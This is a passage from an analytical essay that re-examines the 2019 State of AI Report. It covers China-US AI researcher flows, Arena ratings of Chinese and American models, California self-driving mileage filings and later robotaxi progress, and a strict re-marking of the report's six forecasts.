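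The outflow has remained low. CSET (2020), discussing that year's State of AI Report, noted that 92% of foreign students who earned AI doctorates in the US went on to work there. Sheehan and Zhuang found that, of the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked at US institutions, 87 were still at US institutions six years later and ten had moved to Chinese ones. But even a few departures can matter a good deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

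This result concerns people who were already in the US, and the inflow of researchers looks much weaker. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that the share of top researchers with Chinese first degrees rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022, and that more of them were working in China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reported that by 2025 nearly 70% of the researchers with Chinese first degrees had stayed in China, more than double the 2019 share.

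Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has fallen 89% since 2017. However, its chart shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), so a rise in departures could account for part of the fall. The data also leave out talent in China, so they are a poor guide to movement between China and the US.

China now needs fewer returning emigrants. Hoover Institution (2026) examined the 356 researchers named on seven papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory known for strong models that anyone can download. More than half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China, and most of those who had trained in the US had returned to China.

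### Chinese and American models in 2026

Counts of papers and people are indirect measures of what a country can build. By 2026 a more direct comparison was available from Arena, a website where people read two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a rating. If one model is *d* points ahead of another, its expected share of the votes is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

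Fortune reports that in May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points on Arena and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. A 300-point lead corresponds to winning about 85% of the votes. By March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led China's Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points, which corresponds to about 56% of the votes. Stanford HAI (2026) describes this as a lead of 2.7%, but the percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage without changing the expected share of votes.

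American and Chinese models have swapped first place several times since early 2025. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 took the lead on Arena's web development leaderboard. The State of AI Report therefore marked as correct its 2025 forecast that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the Americans on a major leaderboard, but noted that this was a lead on one task and "not overall or sustained model supremacy". Votes on everyday questions may also miss a larger gap on long and difficult work, where voters cannot easily tell which answer is right.

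The US still produces more of the models that Stanford considers notable. In April 2026, Fortune reported 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, and Stanford has since raised those counts to 59 and 35. Despite the "two distinct internets" of 2019, some American companies now use Chinese models. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American startups build on Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen, which they can download and adapt, and that they often cite a combination of performance and cost.

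## Road mileage and marked forecasts: self-driving cars and five other predictions

Benaich and Hogarth were much less enthusiastic about self-driving cars than about language models. On slides 68 to 72 they described an industry that had spent billions of dollars but kept missing its own launch dates and had done very little driving. The delays continued in July 2019, a few weeks after the report came out, when General Motors' self-driving company Cruise dropped its plan to open a taxi service that year.

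The report's mileage figures came from California, where companies that test self-driving cars on public roads must report their mileage to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. In the 2018 filings, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reported over a million miles, 2.8 times as many as Cruise. All the companies together drove about one mile for every 150,000 driven by the state's human drivers (0.00066%). Their total was 2.05 million miles, up from about 500,000 a year earlier (California DMV, 2019).

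### What the California filings leave out

Companies have to file these figures, which makes them better evidence than a promised launch date. But companies need not report driving in other states, on private roads or test tracks, in simulation, or with any system below Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation (California DMV, 2020). Below Level 3, a person has to watch the road even when the car steers itself.

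The California filings leave out driving in other states, which matters most for Waymo. The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California* (2020) quotes the company as saying that most of its real-world driving was elsewhere, in places such as Phoenix and Detroit. The filings are therefore good evidence that Californians rarely met a self-driving car, but they badly understate how much Waymo, the largest company, drove.

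The 0.00066% comparison with human drivers is also less exact than it looks. Hogarth and Benaich gave the 2019 share as 0.000737%, which is 12% higher, even though they reported that the test cars had driven 42% more miles. Both can be true only if Californians drove 27% more in 2019 than in 2018. The two editions almost certainly used different estimates of human driving, though the share is tiny on either estimate.

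The filings also count disengagements, the occasions when the technology failed or the safety driver had to take over. Companies can be ranked by miles per disengagement, but the DMV warns against using the reports to compare them, as they have different policies on when a driver should step in. Baidu's figure rose from 206 miles to 18,050 in one year, overtaking Waymo's 13,219. Hogarth and Benaich reasonably thought this "too good to be true". However, they wrongly placed Baidu in the bottom 5% for 2018. The Robot Report's table ranks it seventh of the 25 companies with a figure for that year.

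### The forecast of 15 million miles

Benaich and Hogarth forecast that self-driving would remain mostly research and development, and that no company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019. They described this limit as equivalent to a year's driving by 1,000 Californians, which comes to 14.4 million miles at 14,435 miles each.

In October 2020 they marked the forecast a hit, citing 1.45 million miles for Waymo, 831,000 for Cruise and 108,000 for Baidu. All three figures are California test miles, and they match the filings that The Robot Report lists. Pony.ai had driven more miles in the state than Baidu, with 174,845. The forecast had no geographical limit, so these figures cannot show whether it came true.

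Waymo's *Where the next 10 million miles will take us* (2018) announced on 10 October 2018 that the company had just passed 10 million miles on public roads. *Waymo Reaches 20 Million Miles of Autonomous Driving* (Pressman, 2020) reports that its chief executive, John Krafcik, said on 6 January 2020 that the total was now beyond 20 million. Waymo therefore drove roughly 10 million miles in 15 months. At a steady pace, it would have driven about 8 million of them in 2019, more than five times the California figure. Even if it drove all 10 million in 2019, it stayed a third below the limit.

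No rival was close. VentureBeat's *Waymo's autonomous cars have driven 20 million miles on public roads* puts Yandex and Baidu at around a million miles each by the second half of 2019. The forecast deserves to be marked a hit, but the true margin was far smaller than the tenfold one the authors' evidence implies.

It was a fairly safe forecast. To prove it wrong, Waymo would have had to drive one and a half times as far in one year as it had in its whole history up to October 2018. But a co-founder of Cruise had told investors in late 2017 that the company would soon be driving a million miles a month, so anyone who believed the industry's claims would have expected a close result.

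The forecast also does not define "self-driving". Hogarth and Benaich mention hundreds of thousands of Teslas equipped with Autopilot, which steers while the driver supervises. If 300,000 of these cars had each driven 50 miles on Autopilot, they would have covered 15 million miles. Hogarth and Benaich clearly didn't mean to include these miles, but they should have specified what counted toward the limit.

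### Robotaxis since 2019

Many of the self-driving companies in the 2019 report ran out of money or gave up. Amazon bought Zoox in 2020 for a reported $1.3 billion, well below its last valuation of $3.2 billion. Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora at the end of 2020. Argo AI closed in October 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen stopped backing it. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

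Waymo continued, and eventually drove 15 million miles in a year with nobody at the wheel. That is a harder test than the forecast's, since most of its miles in 2019 had a safety driver. According to a September 2024 article from The Verge, copied on The Verge Today, its driverless total was 7.1 million miles in the data released in December 2023 and over 22.2 million by June 2024. It therefore passed 15 million driverless miles in the twelve months to June 2024, five years after the forecast. During 2026 Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week.

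By October 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 American cities and providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Huxiu's *Robotaxi，光会“开车”还不够* (2026). That was about half of the million a week that Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) had forecast by the end of 2026. Tesla had registered 319 of its Cybercabs in Texas. Chinese companies had more than 4,000 robotaxis but used them less intensively, although Pony.ai was making a profit per vehicle in Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

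Distance driven has become a worse measure of success now that the cars carry passengers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state data to show that Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, its best month there. Nearly half of its miles were driven without a passenger.

The test filings are now even less informative than in 2019. California DMV (2026) reports just over 9 million miles for all companies with testing permits in the year to November 2025. Waymo drives that far in a little over two weeks, but its paid service runs under a different kind of permit, so the miles it drives for that service don't appear in the test reports.

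Crash rates are more useful because they measure how well the cars drive. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates the rate for human drivers in the same areas at 3.77, so its own rate is 82% lower. Waymo did this analysis itself and raised the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction still about 74%. Huxiu also cites an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. Over about 50 million miles, the study found 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

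The human rates in Waymo's analysis exclude freeways, where Waymo had its most serious recent setback. California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after its cars entered construction zones, calling the problem "an imminent hazard to public safety". Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. Unusual conditions have caused trouble on city streets too. Huxiu describes large numbers of Waymo cars stalling and blocking traffic in San Francisco during a power cut and again during Independence Day celebrations.

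### The six forecasts of 2019

The self-driving forecast was one of six. Quotations in the table come from the scorecard on the State of AI Report website. "NLP" is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech.

| Forecast | Evidence given in October 2020 | Authors' mark | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A wave of new start-ups applying the recent breakthroughs from NLP research" raises over $100 million in total within 12 months | Eleven named companies, including Gong.io ($200 million) and ASAPP ($185 million) | Hit | Partial: enough money, but not new companies |
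| Self-driving "remains largely at the R&D stage" and no company drives over 15 million miles in 2019 | Waymo 1.45 million, Cruise 831,000, Baidu 108,000 | Hit | Hit, but on different evidence |
| A big company other than Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon or Microsoft adopts privacy-preserving machine learning "to beef up their data security and user privacy policy" | MELLODY, a drug-discovery consortium including GlaxoSmithKline, Merck and Novartis | Hit | Partial: began earlier, and did not concern users |
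| Universities and colleges "establish purpose-built AI undergraduate degrees to fill talent void" | Carnegie Mellon, New York University, and institutions in Singapore and Abu Dhabi | Hit | Hit, but mostly on different evidence |
| Google has "a major breakthrough in quantum computing hardware", triggering "at least 5 new startups" in quantum machine learning | Google's result of October 2019 and four companies | Partial | Partial: none of the four was new |
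| AI governance "becomes a bigger topic" and at least one leading AI developer substantially changes how it is governed | None: the authors saw only "business as usual" | Miss | Miss, though Facebook is arguable |

Hogarth and Benaich shortened the forecasts when they marked them in 2020, and in three cases they dropped a condition that their evidence doesn't meet. In the full forecasts, the language companies had to be applying recent breakthroughs, the privacy techniques had to improve a company's user privacy policy, and Google's result had to prompt the founding of the new quantum companies. The website has restored the full wording but kept the marks.

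**Language companies.** The eleven companies raised about $720 million, seven times the threshold. Gong raised its $200 million in August 2020, after the twelve months were over, but the other ten still raised about $520 million. However, the forecast was about new companies, and all eleven appear to have existed by the end of 2017, before the pretrained models it had in view. Gong, which analyses recorded sales calls, dates from 2015. Some of the companies probably adopted the newer methods later, but the authors offer no evidence of it. Their list shows that investors liked language software, which is a weaker claim than the forecast. Cohere, which started in Toronto in 2019 to build language models, is a better example of what they had in mind, but it did not raise its first large round, of $40 million, until 2021.

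**Privacy.** MELLODY let ten drug companies train models on each other's data without seeing it. Each company trained on its own records of how chemical compounds behave and shared only the resulting changes to the model's weights. The project began on 1 June 2019, four weeks before the forecast, so Hogarth and Benaich can't be credited with foreseeing the companies' decision to join. The forecast also mentioned user privacy, whereas MELLODY protects trade secrets, and their own slide describes its data as "proprietary". The best case for their mark is that trade secrets fall under "data security" and that the companies were still building the system during the forecast year, which is enough for a partial.

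**Degrees.** The forecast of new undergraduate AI degrees was better than the evidence cited for it. Carnegie Mellon announced its AI degree in May 2018 and admitted students that autumn, and the first of them graduated in 2020. Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence taught only postgraduates at first, and New York University's new degree was in data science. Only the Singapore University of Technology and Design's degree in design and AI qualifies. The evidence left out a far stronger example from China, a country to which the report had devoted a whole part. In early 2020 China's education ministry approved new AI undergraduate degrees at about 180 universities.

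**Quantum computing.** In October 2019 Google announced that its 53-qubit Sycamore chip had taken 200 seconds to do a calculation that would take the best supercomputer 10,000 years. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. The task, sampling from the outputs of random quantum circuits, had no practical use. IBM objected that a supercomputer with enough disk storage could do it in two and a half days, and other researchers later cut the time to hours. These faster times weaken Google's comparison with supercomputers more than the claim of a hardware breakthrough, since the chip did perform as described.

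The second half of the forecast failed more clearly than the mark suggests. The authors marked the forecast as partial because they could find only four companies working explicitly on quantum machine learning, one short of five. But Cambridge Quantum and QC Ware date from 2014, Xanadu from 2016 and Rahko from 2018, so Google's result cannot have triggered any of them, and none counts towards the forecast. A partial is still fair, because Google did achieve the breakthrough, which was the other half of the prediction.

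**Governance.** The authors may have marked this forecast too harshly. Facebook published the charter of its Oversight Board in September 2019 and named the first members in May 2020. The board can overrule the company, including Mark Zuckerberg, on whether a post stays up. Facebook was a major AI company, and giving outsiders binding power over some of its decisions was a substantial change. However, the forecast was about companies responding to more powerful AI, while the board judged posts and Zuckerberg kept control of everything else.

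OpenAI would clearly have fulfilled this forecast in other years. It created a profit-making arm with capped returns in March 2019, three months too early to count. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but within five days he was back and most of the board was leaving. In October 2025 the profit-making arm became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The original non-profit remained in control.

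### The score

The State of AI Report marked its six 2019 forecasts as four hits, one partial and one miss, or 75% with half credit for the partial. This is its best year, with the others ranging from 44% to 69%. The report gives 57% for all 69 forecasts marked so far.

On the strict reading, two predictions were hits, three were partial hits and one was a miss, which gives a score of 58%. Counting the Facebook prediction as a partial hit would raise the score to 67%. Neither figure is directly comparable with the series average, because nobody has marked the other years as strictly.

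Six forecasts are too few to show that 2019 was a special year. Somebody whose forecasts came true 57% of the time would get at least five out of six right about one time in five. The choice of subjects also helped. Up to the 2024 report, the authors scored only 38% on geopolitics, 38% on investment and 44% on hardware, and they classified none of the 2019 forecasts under those subjects. They classified three under industry, where they scored 75%. Without those three hits, two of which look generously marked, their industry score would be 64%.

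The marking also came late. The forecasts covered twelve months, but the next edition appeared on 1 October 2020, fifteen months after the 2019 report. The extra time could let in evidence from after the deadline, as it did with Gong's funding, though there it didn't change the result.

The one outside check on how hard the forecasts were concerns the following year's list. In Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), 31 people on a forecasting website guessed how many of that year's eight predictions the report's authors would judge true. The median guess was four, which is some evidence that the authors weren't simply choosing certainties. The authors marked five as true.

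They defend themselves against the charge of generous marking by saying that they publish a reason with every mark, so that "the evidence to disagree is on the page". This is partly true. Anyone can look up when the four quantum companies began, because they named them. But they gave Waymo's 1.45 million miles without mentioning that the figure covered only California, and a reader who did not know the filings would have had no reason to doubt it.
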